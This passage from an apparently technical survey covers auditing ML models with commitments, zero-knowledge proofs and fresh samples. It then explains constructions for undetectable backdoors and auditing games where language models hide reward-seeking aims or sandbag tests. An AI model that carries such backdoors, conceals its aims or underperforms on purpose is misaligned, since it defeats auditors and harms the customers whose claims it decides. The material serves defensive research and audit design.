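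Proofs about the dataset as a whole, such as its average claim or its share of women, are easier to introduce because they don't involve the customers. They have the same weakness as the statistical tests, since a provider can forge data with whatever property the auditor asks for. Such a proof is more useful when the auditor cares about the property itself. For example, proving a limit on records per customer would repair the privacy certificate, as long as the insurer cannot give one customer several identities.

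A third option is to take the data from a trusted source. A regulator or public registry could hold the claims and sign a commitment to the full dataset, and the insurer would prove that it trained on exactly those records. The insurer could then neither invent claims nor leave any out. This option gives the strongest protection of the three, but someone has to pay for the registry, and the auditor has to trust whoever runs it. The option also rules out training on private data that the registry does not hold.

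It would be cheaper for the insurer to publish a commitment to its claim records every month. It could not tailor those records to an audit set that did not exist yet, but it could still invent or duplicate claims for other reasons.

### Directional sharpness

Some certificates simply assume that one of these safeguards is in place. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, from June 2026, proposes a way to certify that a model will perform well on new data without using a test set. It builds on *sharpness*, which measures how much the error on the training data can grow when the weights change slightly:

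sharpness(w) = the largest value of L(w + e) − L(w) over all small changes e,

where w stands for the weights and L for the average training loss. Networks with low sharpness tend to do better on new data. The new measure applies a series of small, partly random changes to the weights and records the sharpness after each. A network in a broad, flat region stays stable, while one in a narrow pocket soon moves somewhere sharper. In the experiments, this exposed overfitted networks and networks with backdoors that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had missed.

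The certificate also takes much less time than a full proof of training. For the image network VGG-11, it took 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes through the data step by step would take an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

However, the certificate is only as reliable as the data behind it, and the paper relies on outside authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs to rule out forgery. L depends on the labels in the committed dataset, so if the insurer has labelled valid claims "deny", low sharpness shows only that the model denies them reliably. A network that memorised its audit claims as small exceptions might be sharp, so the measure could catch some forgeries by accident, but the paper does not test this. The measure does not apply to decision trees, which have no continuous weights to change.

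## Fixing the model before the audit data are drawn

An auditor who only wants to know how often a model errs can leave the training data unchecked. Forged data work because the provider builds them around claims it has already seen, so the auditor can defeat them by choosing the claims later. Luck and colleagues call this protocol *commit-sample-prove*:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
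2. The auditor then draws n claims at random from the population and sends them to the provider with the correct decisions.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those claims is no higher than the pass mark.

A fresh valid claim rarely lands in one of the small boxes where the insurer's forged decision tree approves claims, so the tree gets at least half of all fresh claims wrong. Even if the auditor drew just 100 claims and allowed seven errors, the tree's chance of passing would be less than one in a quadrillion. The insurer cannot change the tree after seeing the claims, because the commitment is binding, and it cannot change individual answers, because the proof covers the committed model's outputs.

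### What a fresh sample guarantees

Once the model is fixed, each claim that the auditor draws is an independent trial, and the model gets it wrong with a probability equal to its true error rate. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of n such trials can stray from the true rate:

Pr[ |measured error − true error| ≥ δ ] ≤ 2exp(−2nδ²).

The inequality holds only if the model does not depend on the sample, which is why the order of the steps matters.

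Let t be the highest true error rate the auditor wants to allow. Luck and colleagues set the pass mark slightly higher, at t + δ, so that a good model rarely fails by chance. A model with a true error of at most t then fails only if the measured error is more than δ too high. A model with a true error above t + 2δ passes only if the measured error is at least δ too low. Each mistake has a probability of at most 2exp(−2nδ²).

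For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.00067, so both error probabilities are below 0.001. Halving δ to 0.01 requires four times as many claims (40,000) for the same exponent.

The guarantee is looser than the announced threshold. If the insurer's limit is 5% and the auditor draws 10,000 claims, the pass mark is 7%, and a pass guarantees only that the true error is at most 9%. The insurer can plan for this, since a model with a true error of 6.5% would pass about 98% of the time. An auditor who cannot accept more than 5% could lower the pass mark to 3%, but only models with a true error of 1% or less would then be guaranteed by the bound to pass. With 40,000 claims, the auditor could set the pass mark at 4%, and the bound would guarantee a pass for models with a true error of up to 3%.

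Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold even at an error rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Under the usual normal approximation, about 2,000 claims are enough to tell a model with a 5% error rate from one with 9% while keeping both risks below 0.001. Using fewer claims means less work, since someone has to determine the correct decision for each claim and the provider has to prove the model's answer to it.

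The bound applies to any model that the provider fixed in advance, whether it came from honest training, forged data or a hand-written rule. A proof of training would therefore add work to an accuracy audit without strengthening its result. Luck and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee. It holds for any standard commitment and zero-knowledge proof, as long as the auditor can find a test on the sample that is rarely wrong about the population. Customers still need proofs of inference, or some substitute, to know that the provider uses the model it committed to.

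The error probability applies to one attempt. An insurer that fails could commit to another bad model and face another sample, and after 100 attempts the bound on its chance of passing at least once would be 6.7%. The auditor therefore has to count and limit attempts.

### Fairness needs a larger sample

For demographic parity, the auditor estimates an approval rate for each group. The measured gap can be off by 2δ only if at least one of the two rates is off by δ. Luck and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each group and add the probabilities:

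Pr[ gap off by 2δ or more ] ≤ 4exp(−2n_min δ²),

where n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. The model passes if the measured gap is at most t + 2δ, and a pass guarantees that the true gap is at most t + 4δ.

Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 people at random and 10% of them belong to a minority. Then n_min is 1,000, and for δ = 0.02 the bound is 4e^(−0.8), or about 1.8. A probability can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To bring it down to 0.001, the smaller group must have

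n_min ≥ ln(4,000) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 10,368 people,

which means a random sample of about 103,700. The table gives the sizes needed for an error limit of 5% or a gap limit of 0.05, with both kinds of mistake held to a probability of 0.001.

| Property | δ | Pass mark | Guaranteed limit | Needed in smaller group | Total sample, 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.02 | 7% | 9% | – | 9,502 |
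| Error rate | 0.01 | 6% | 7% | – | 38,005 |
| Parity gap | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 10,368 | 103,700 |
| Parity gap | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 41,471 | 414,700 |
| Parity gap | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 165,881 | 1.66 million |

An auditor who can sample each group separately needs far fewer people. For δ = 0.02, 10,368 from each group make 20,736 in total.

The sample of 10,000 is still useful, even though the bound is worthless. By the normal approximation, the chance that the sample understates the gap by 0.04 or more is at most about 0.8%. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would take about 1,660 people from the minority. An auditor who wants a strict proof for every possible model needs the larger sample.

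### What a random sample misses

A random sample says little about rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, the probability that 10,000 random queries all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. One sighting would also not be enough to fail the model, because with a 7% pass mark it can make 700 errors in a sample of 10,000 and still pass. If the insurer handles a million claims a year, the behaviour affects 100 people. In this example the behaviour is rare by chance, but a provider can make it far harder to find by hiding it behind a secret trigger.

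The insurer can also choose which claims to get wrong. If 60 of every 100 claims are valid, a 5% error limit lets it wrongly deny 5 of those 60, or one valid claim in 12. It could pick the most expensive ones. To prevent this, the auditor would have to test accuracy on expensive claims with a separate sample of several thousand.

An audit can also mislead if its sample differs from the claims the model decides in use. Suppose a model errs on 2% of routine claims and 25% of complex ones. If one claim in ten in the auditor's sample is complex, the error rate in the audit is 4.3%. If three in ten are complex once the model is in use, the error rate there is 8.9%. Drawing the sample after the commitment does not fix this, and a dishonest provider can exploit the difference without knowing which claims the auditor will use. For example, if the auditor invents its claims and always uses round sums,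 the insurer can train a model to decide claims for round sums correctly and deny the rest.

### Keeping the audit data fresh

In the basic protocol, the provider sees the whole audit set once it has committed. It can use those claims to forge data for its next model, so the auditor cannot use them again. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on public test data, or reuses a test set after the provider has learned a substantial part of it. They suggest three alternatives: collect new data each time, keep the test data hidden during the audit, or check the answers that real customers receive.

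Collecting new data is the simplest option. An auditor of the insurer could wait for claims filed after the commitment and have independent assessors decide them. But at half an hour per claim, 10,000 claims would take one assessor 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A demographic parity audit needs no correct answers, so it doesn't need the assessors. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, raise another objection, that a dishonest auditor could rig the result by choosing unrepresentative data.

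For hidden test data, they suggest *secure multiparty computation*, which lets two parties compute a result from secret inputs without learning anything beyond that result. The provider would supply the model, the auditor would supply the claims, and both would learn only whether the model passed. Even this verdict gives the provider a little information, because it can choose each new model based on all earlier verdicts. Over ten audits, its strategy can involve at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different models. With 10,000 hidden claims, the bound on the chance that some bad model passes rises from 0.00067 to about 0.69, which leaves almost no guarantee.

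A larger hidden set restores the guarantee. Because the bound shrinks exponentially as the set grows, keeping the total risk of ten audits below 0.001 would take about 18,200 claims, less than twice the number needed for one audit. This figure assumes that the provider learns only whether it passed or failed. An auditor who also announced the exact error rate would reveal more, and a leak of the claims would void the guarantee. The claims that customers file may also change from year to year, which would make the hidden set out of date.

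### Checking the answers that customers receive

Auditing on live queries avoids a mismatched sample, because the auditor measures the model on the people it serves. One reason *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* gives for certifying fairness during deployment is that a certificate based on a fixed dataset can fail when the customers change.

OATH also fixes the model before the audit data are drawn. The provider commits to its model before customers send their queries, and each customer sends the auditor a hash of the query and the answer. At the audit, the provider commits to its full record of queries and answers and proves in zero knowledge that the gap between the groups is within the limit. The auditor then picks ν records at random from each group. For each record, the provider proves that the certified model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches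 the customer's hash.

To shift the measured gap by ε, the provider has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. Each check in that group therefore has at least that chance of exposing it, and

P(caught) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

Franzese and colleagues recommend 7,600 checks in total, or 3,800 per group. With that many checks, a provider that hides 0.01 of its gap has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. The chance rises to about 7 in 100,000 if it hides 0.005, and to 0.9% if it hides 0.0025. These limits are much tighter than those from a fresh sample of similar size, because OATH computes the gap over every recorded query. It therefore has no sampling error for those customers, and the random checks only have to find false records.

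Customers wait about 0.23 seconds longer for an answer. Auditing a logistic regression model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate that certifying the model and auditing a million queries would take 115 days of computing, while proving every answer separately would take 17 years.

If the provider rigged the data behind OATH's initial certificate, some people would receive unfair decisions before this audit exposed the rigging. Franzese and colleagues also assume that the provider, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that nobody can create fake customers. Suppose the insurer approves 60% of 10,000 claims from one group and 50% of 10,000 from the other. If it could file and approve just over 1,100 fake claims for the second group, it would halve the gap in approval rates to 5 percentage points.

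To measure accuracy as well, the auditor would need the correct decisions on real customers' claims, which somebody would have to work out independently.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) goes further by giving each customer a separate certificate. The certificate measures *individual fairness*, or how similarly the model treats similar people, for inputs close to that customer's query. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is correct and that the committed model produced the answer. *FairProof* needs no reference dataset that could be forged or leaked, but it gives no assurance before deployment. The proofs are also slow. According to Franzese and colleagues, a customer would wait almost four minutes for an answer from a network with only 130 parameters. A model that denied everyone would earn a perfect certificate each time, because it treats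 similar people identically.

### Properties without an audit set

Testing a model on a sample of inputs, however large, cannot establish some properties of the training process, such as differential privacy or whether the insurer used medical records it had no right to use. Luck and colleagues leave open how to certify such properties securely.

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) certifies the training for group fairness instead of testing the model on a fresh sample, out of concern that the result of a later test can depend heavily on the test samples chosen. Its decision-tree algorithm limits unfairness as it builds the tree. The company commits to the tree and its training data, then proves that the paths the training records take through the tree stay within the fairness bounds. This takes less than two minutes on four common datasets.

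The certificate depends on the company committing honestly to its real training data. A company that invents the data can pass with a model that treats the invented people fairly but not its customers. Luck and colleagues think the auditor's fresh sample could replace the training data in this proof. However, the proof also checks fairness at the tree's inner branches, and nobody has yet shown that the results of those checks on a sample hold for the population.

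### When nine published schemes reveal their data

Luck and colleagues assessed nine certification schemes by whether the model is committed before the audit data are disclosed, and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged data. Three of the six certify accuracy: one by Zhang and colleagues for decision trees, zkCNN for image networks, and ezDPS for a pipeline based on support vector machines. These three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their designers suggest.

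The weakest arrangement is in *P2NIA* (2025), where the provider makes the audit set itself. The provider labels part of its internal data with its model, generates synthetic records with differential privacy to protect the people involved, and sends these to the auditor, who measures the fairness gap. Nothing proves that the labels came from the model, so the provider can write in fair ones. Adding proofs of inference and training would stop that, but the provider would still know the audit data before fixing the model.

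| Scheme | Property | When the provider knows the audit data | Open to forged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | Not specified; public data suggested | If the data are public |
| zkCNN | Accuracy | Not specified; public data suggested | If the data are public |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | Not specified; public data suggested | If the data are public |
| *Confidential-PROFITT* | Group fairness | From the start; uses its own training data | Yes |
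| *P2NIA* | Group fairness | From the start; creates the data | Yes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differential privacy | No audit set; chooses the training data | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy | After committing to the model | No |
| OATH | Group fairness | Customers' queries arrive after the commitment | No |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | Each query arrives during use | No |

The three accuracy schemes are easy to repair because their proofs can serve as the last step of commit-sample-prove, with no change to the cryptography. Kang and colleagues already use a safe order and add a financial penalty. The provider and the client both place money in escrow, and a provider that cannot prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit.

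Even the three schemes that resist forged data certify the model only on the test set or on queries that customers have already sent. None gives a bound for the wider population like the one from Hoeffding's inequality. For Kang and colleagues' scheme, an auditor could probably add one by drawing a large enough test set at random.

### A language model's loss

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, applies the same order to language models. The provider commits to a model, then proves how well it performs on text that the auditor chose after the commitment. Although the paper's full title calls the method a proof of training, the proof does not cover the training data, the gradients or the optimizer, so a company that had copied another developer's weights could pass as easily as one that had trained its own.

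The auditor first announces what it will measure and the range of acceptable results. The provider fixes the model's architecture and commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the test sequences, which both sides can read from that point on. The provider proves the result, which by default is the model's *loss*,

loss = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it),

where a token is a word or part of a word. A lower loss means that the model gave the actual text a higher probability.

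The auditor can make other measurements by changing only the end of the calculation. The difference in loss between texts about two groups can serve as a fairness measure. An unusually low loss on one private document suggests that the model memorised it. For a safety check, the auditor can measure the loss on examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

The proving times are for a single sequence of 512 tokens on one Nvidia A100 processor:

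| Model size | Committing to the weights | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |
| 13 billion parameters | not stated separately | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

For the smaller models, each proof is 17 to 20 mebibytes. The provider commits to the weights once and can reuse that commitment in later audits. Unlike with Kaizen, the time does not depend on how long the model trained. However, the figures are sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations on artificial numbers, not results from a complete audit of a real model.

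They also leave out the time needed to prove results on a large sample. If that time grows in proportion to the number of sequences, proving the results of a 13-billion-parameter model on 10,000 sequences would take about 15 days on one processor. Hoeffding's inequality also does not apply directly to the loss, which has no upper limit, so the auditor would have to cap the loss or score each answer as right or wrong.

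The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers, so the certificate applies exactly only if the provider deploys that copy.

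## Backdoors that no query will find

An auditor who keeps sending random queries will eventually see a fault that affects one claim in 10,000. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a provider can hide a fault that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested sum. It could then sell this service to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

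An insurer could use such a backdoor to deny valid claims one at a time. The insurer probably fills in some fields of each claim itself, such as the reference number and the time of receipt, and could choose values that trigger a denial. The customer's proof of inference would still be valid.

Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of secrecy. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. It is *white-box undetectable* if this holds even for algorithms that see all the weights. If h is the honest model and h̃ the backdoored one, then for every efficient algorithm A that answers 0 or 1, the difference

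| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

has to shrink faster than any power of 1/n, where n is a security parameter such as the length of the key.

### A model that checks for a signature

The first construction uses *digital signatures*, which let a phone confirm that a software update comes from its manufacturer. The signer creates a signature with a secret signing key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

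The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is invalid, as it practically always is, the model gives the same answer as the original. If it is valid, the model gives whatever answer the key holder has chosen.

By the theorem, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. Such schemes exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The commitments in a cryptographic audit also depend on one-way functions, so an auditor can hardly object to assuming they exist.

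The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so an auditor who found a difference by querying would have forged a signature. This proof covers every efficient way of choosing queries, including strategies that adapt to earlier answers.

If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of activating a backdoor, an auditor who had sent a billion random queries every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever activating it.

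The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that someone who sees many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. It needs inputs with enough room for a signature, typically several hundred bits. A claim that includes photographs or scanned documents has plenty of room, unlike one described by ten numbers.

### Why a fresh audit set does not help

Suppose the insurer commits to a backdoored model and the auditor then draws 10,000 new claims. The audit correctly estimates the error rate for the whole population, because ordinary claims practically never contain a valid signature. A larger sample would only make the estimate more precise. The forged decision tree failed this audit because it got ordinary claims wrong, but the backdoored model decides them exactly as the original would.

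Checking the answers that customers receive could help a little, because the auditor's records would include any triggered claims. If the insurer used its backdoor often enough against one group, the auditor would detect it from the gap in approval rates, but occasional use would look like ordinary error.

### What a proof of training excludes

An inspector who saw the weights might find the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it there. A sound proof of training rules it out without anyone inspecting the weights, because no step of the declared training adds a signature check, and the proof would expose one that the insurer inserted afterwards.

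The auditor has to review the training program. Otherwise the insurer could write a program whose last step inserts the check, and truthfully prove that it ran that program. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training suitable when the provider supplies only computing power, but they consider the problem considerably harder when it also supplies the expertise.

In *zkDL* (2023), a system for proving neural network training, the prover commits to its starting weights together with the data, but the commitment does not show how the prover chose those weights. Unless the auditor has some other control over them, the insurer could put the signature check in them before the first training step.

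Training would not necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that ordinary examples never activate the check, so in most natural versions its weights have zero gradient and don't change. They also prove that any network can be rebuilt, at roughly the same size, so that gradient descent never changes it. The insurer could therefore prove every training step honestly and still end up with a backdoored model. Proofs of fine-tuning have a similar gap, because they don't cover the original model's training.

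The remaining place to hide a backdoor is the training data, which the insurer also supplies. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a provider cannot install a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection through the labels of its data alone. If training can learn the secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the provider's training will not learn it either.

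Kaneko's theorem assumes that the provider trains on the same distribution of inputs on which the backdoor has to work. It does not cover training inputs that the provider optimised against a secret key. The defender also needs the weights and a representative set of triggered inputs, and an outside auditor usually has neither. An insurer can still train an ordinary backdoor into its model with poisoned labels. The model would pass a proof of training and might well pass a black-box audit.

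### Tampering with the random draws

In the second construction, the provider runs the declared algorithm faithfully on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for *random Fourier features*, a method whose models have the form

decision(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the input as a list of numbers. The algorithm draws each vector gᵢ and each shift bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training fits only the weights wᵢ.

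The provider replaces the random vectors gᵢ with vectors that look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret vector s. Adding s to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by roughly an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose the model has two cosines with values 0.8 and −0.2, and weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Its score is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, so it approves the claim. After the insurer adds s, the values are about −0.8 and 0.2, the score is about −0.14, and the model denies the claim. The reversal works whatever weights training produces, provided the original score is not too close to zero.

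This backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption. Honest and backdoored training are identical after the random draws, so a method for distinguishing the finished models would also distinguish the draws. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient method can do that, so an inspector can have the weights, the training data and the random numbers and still not find the backdoor.

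The result also limits what an auditor can certify about robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't alter the decision. An efficient test that reliably rejects the backdoored model must also reject honest models trained by the same algorithm, because it cannot distinguish them.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Adding the same vector s to any claim activates it, so anyone who sees one claim before and after the change can subtract the two to find s and use it on any other claim.

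### Who supplies the randomness

A proof of training establishes that h = Train(D, r), and in the second construction this is true of the backdoored model h. The data D are clean, the provider followed every step, and r is the randomness it used. The model will therefore pass a proof of training that lets the provider choose r freely.

Re-running the training would not expose the tampering either, because the auditor would start from the same tampered numbers and get the same result. The verifier in Liu and Sharma's system can examine the full starting state, but that would not help if the tampered numbers are indistinguishable from random ones.

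The remedy is to take the choice away from the provider. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, that the provider could prove it drew the numbers correctly, or that several servers, not all of them dishonest, could generate them together. The auditor and the provider can also draw the numbers jointly, much as Shamsabadi and colleagues have them do for the noise in their privacy certificate:

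1. The provider commits to its data, its training program and a random number r₁.
2. The auditor sends a random number r₂.
3. The provider combines the two numbers into a seed, r₁ XOR r₂, which has a 1 wherever their binary digits differ.
4. A public generator expands the seed into the starting weights and every other random choice. The proof of training covers this expansion.

If r₁ is 0110 and r₂ is 1011, the seed is 1101. The provider cannot control the seed because it fixed r₁ before seeing r₂, and the auditor cannot control it as long as r₁ is random and still secret when the auditor chooses r₂. The model then comes from the same distribution as any model trained honestly on that data, so the provider cannot plant the hidden relationship.

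The random bits can come from a public source instead of the auditor. Bell and colleagues describe a proposal to use the randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Combining several sources with XOR gives random bits if at least one source is truly random and no source has access to the others' bits before supplying its own.

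The provider has to commit before anyone knows the random bits. Otherwise it could look at the starting weights and design its training data around them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a suitable method from NIST's beacon project. Someone publishes a statement S first, and the seed is then

Hash(S, R),

where R is a later value from the beacon. For a proof of training, S would contain the commitments to the data and the program. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) gets a similar effect by deriving the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, so that a trainer cannot prepare a run in advance.

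Existing proofs of training differ in how much of this they enforce. Choi and colleagues compute a seed from the dataset, and that seed also sets the starting weights. The provider can choose among many honest runs, but it cannot start with tampered weights and then find a dataset that would produce them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues start from random weights or a public model, but their public random bits set only the training order. To rule out the second construction, an auditor would have to require certified randomness for the starting weights too.

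The generator that expands the seed also has to be sound. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 paper, cites the precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor.

### Deeper networks and language models

The signature construction works for any model, but the proofs of white-box undetectability apply to much narrower classes. Besides random Fourier features, the 2022 paper covers *ReLU networks* with a single hidden layer of random weights. (A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.) That proof assumes that *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a weak pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is computationally hard.

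Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that the ReLU guarantee is weaker than cryptographers normally require. An inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but not faster than every power of 1/n. They consider both white-box constructions mainly of theoretical interest, because modern networks train all their layers. The 2022 paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

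*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the backdoor, so the key gives the provider little special power. It also follows that honest models of this type have the same weakness, and that jointly drawn randomness would not remove it.

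Their own construction extends to networks of any depth, under three restrictions:

- The first layer compresses the input with a random matrix that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

This backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. In a small demonstration, the network's representation of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of an altered copy than to that of a different boot. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

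Only the random draws for the first layer differ from honest training, so the remedy is again to certify the randomness. Inspecting the weights would help even less than before, because if the first layer reduces n input values to m, an inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, even with unlimited computing power.

| Backdoor | Models covered | Hidden from | Assumption needed to hide it |
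|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered draws, 2022 | Random Fourier features | Inspection of weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Tampered draws, 2022 | ReLU networks with one random hidden layer | Inspection of weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Tampered draws, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Inspection with unlimited computing power | None |

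Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of language models. Their method uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a powerful way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues call far from practical. Even the honest models in their proof must contain scrambled programs, so it does not apply to language models as developers normally train them. Draguns and colleagues built language-model backdoors that no efficient attacker can activate without the key, even with access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, an inspector might still be able to tell that such a model is unusual.

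Eggen and colleagues describe a backdoor for ordinary image networks that none of five standard defences could disable without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it is undetectable. The provider adds it by editing the weights after training, so a complete proof of training would reject the released model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. One method, proposed in the 2022 paper, is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the trigger has little effect. But a provider who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model's answers worse.

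*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents an approach that does not depend on the size of the trigger. The paper compares it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them, and illustrates it with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 40, asks the program for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, and then asks it to add the results, 57 and −15, which gives 42. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right.

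The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. For example, if the right payout is close to a linear function of a claim's features, the defender can work out the payout for one claim from the model's answers to other claims. Each of those other claims looks like a random draw from the population, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Adding noise to the original claim works less well because it only produces claims close to the original, and a provider can corrupt the model's answers to all of those.

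Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can describe, they can produce an entire clean model. The methods need only queries to the suspect model and assume nothing about it that the defender cannot check directly. The answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

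An auditor could require the insurer to use such a procedure for every claim. The proof of inference would then have to cover the extra queries and their random selection, since an insurer that controlled the selection could undo the protection. The procedure also has to take less compute than training a new model, or the auditor might as well replace the insurer's model.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees the whole model and must decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the result as showing that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially everything a reasonably fast program can compute. In this setting the attacker chooses the task, while Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that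 nature sets the correct answers. An insurer's auditor would therefore need evidence that the right decisions on claims follow one of the simple patterns for which removal works.

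## Hidden aims in language models

An auditor of the claims model knows what to measure, because every claim has a right decision. Suppose the insurer also runs a chatbot, built on a language model, that helps customers file claims. The auditor may fear that the chatbot talks people out of valid claims, perhaps only when they seem unsure what their policy covers. No single score measures this, because a conversation can go wrong in many ways, and an auditor can't write a test for a problem without knowing what to look for.

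Ordinary test scores are also harder to trust, because language models learn from so much text that it may include the auditor's questions. Talwar (2026) asks in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* when an audit can still succeed if the model may have trained on the test data. An auditor who sees only the answers to the test questions can succeed only if nearly all the inputs that matter come from a small set. Otherwise the model could have memorised the test, as the forged decision tree did, and its answers would reveal little about how it handles other inputs.

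Most of the evidence on hidden aims comes from *auditing games*. Researchers train a model to behave in a way it doesn't disclose, and auditors who haven't been told what the behavior is try to find it.

### Games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden aim. The model had learned to seek high scores from a *reward model*, a second model that grades answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

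One successful method was to examine the model's internals. Teams used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can often match to a concept, and examined the components that became active (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning had a 0% success rate in that game under realistic conditions.

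That game included no innocent models designed to mislead the teams, so it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. *Sandbagging* means that a model conceals what it can do, which could let a dangerous model pass a safety test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prepared five models: two that deliberately did badly in certain tests, and three innocent ones with odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

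A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the sandbagging models from the innocent ones. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used *probes*, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly identified all three innocent models as sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues blame the team's heavy reliance on transcripts and prompts. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, while the innocent models' odd habits made them look suspicious.

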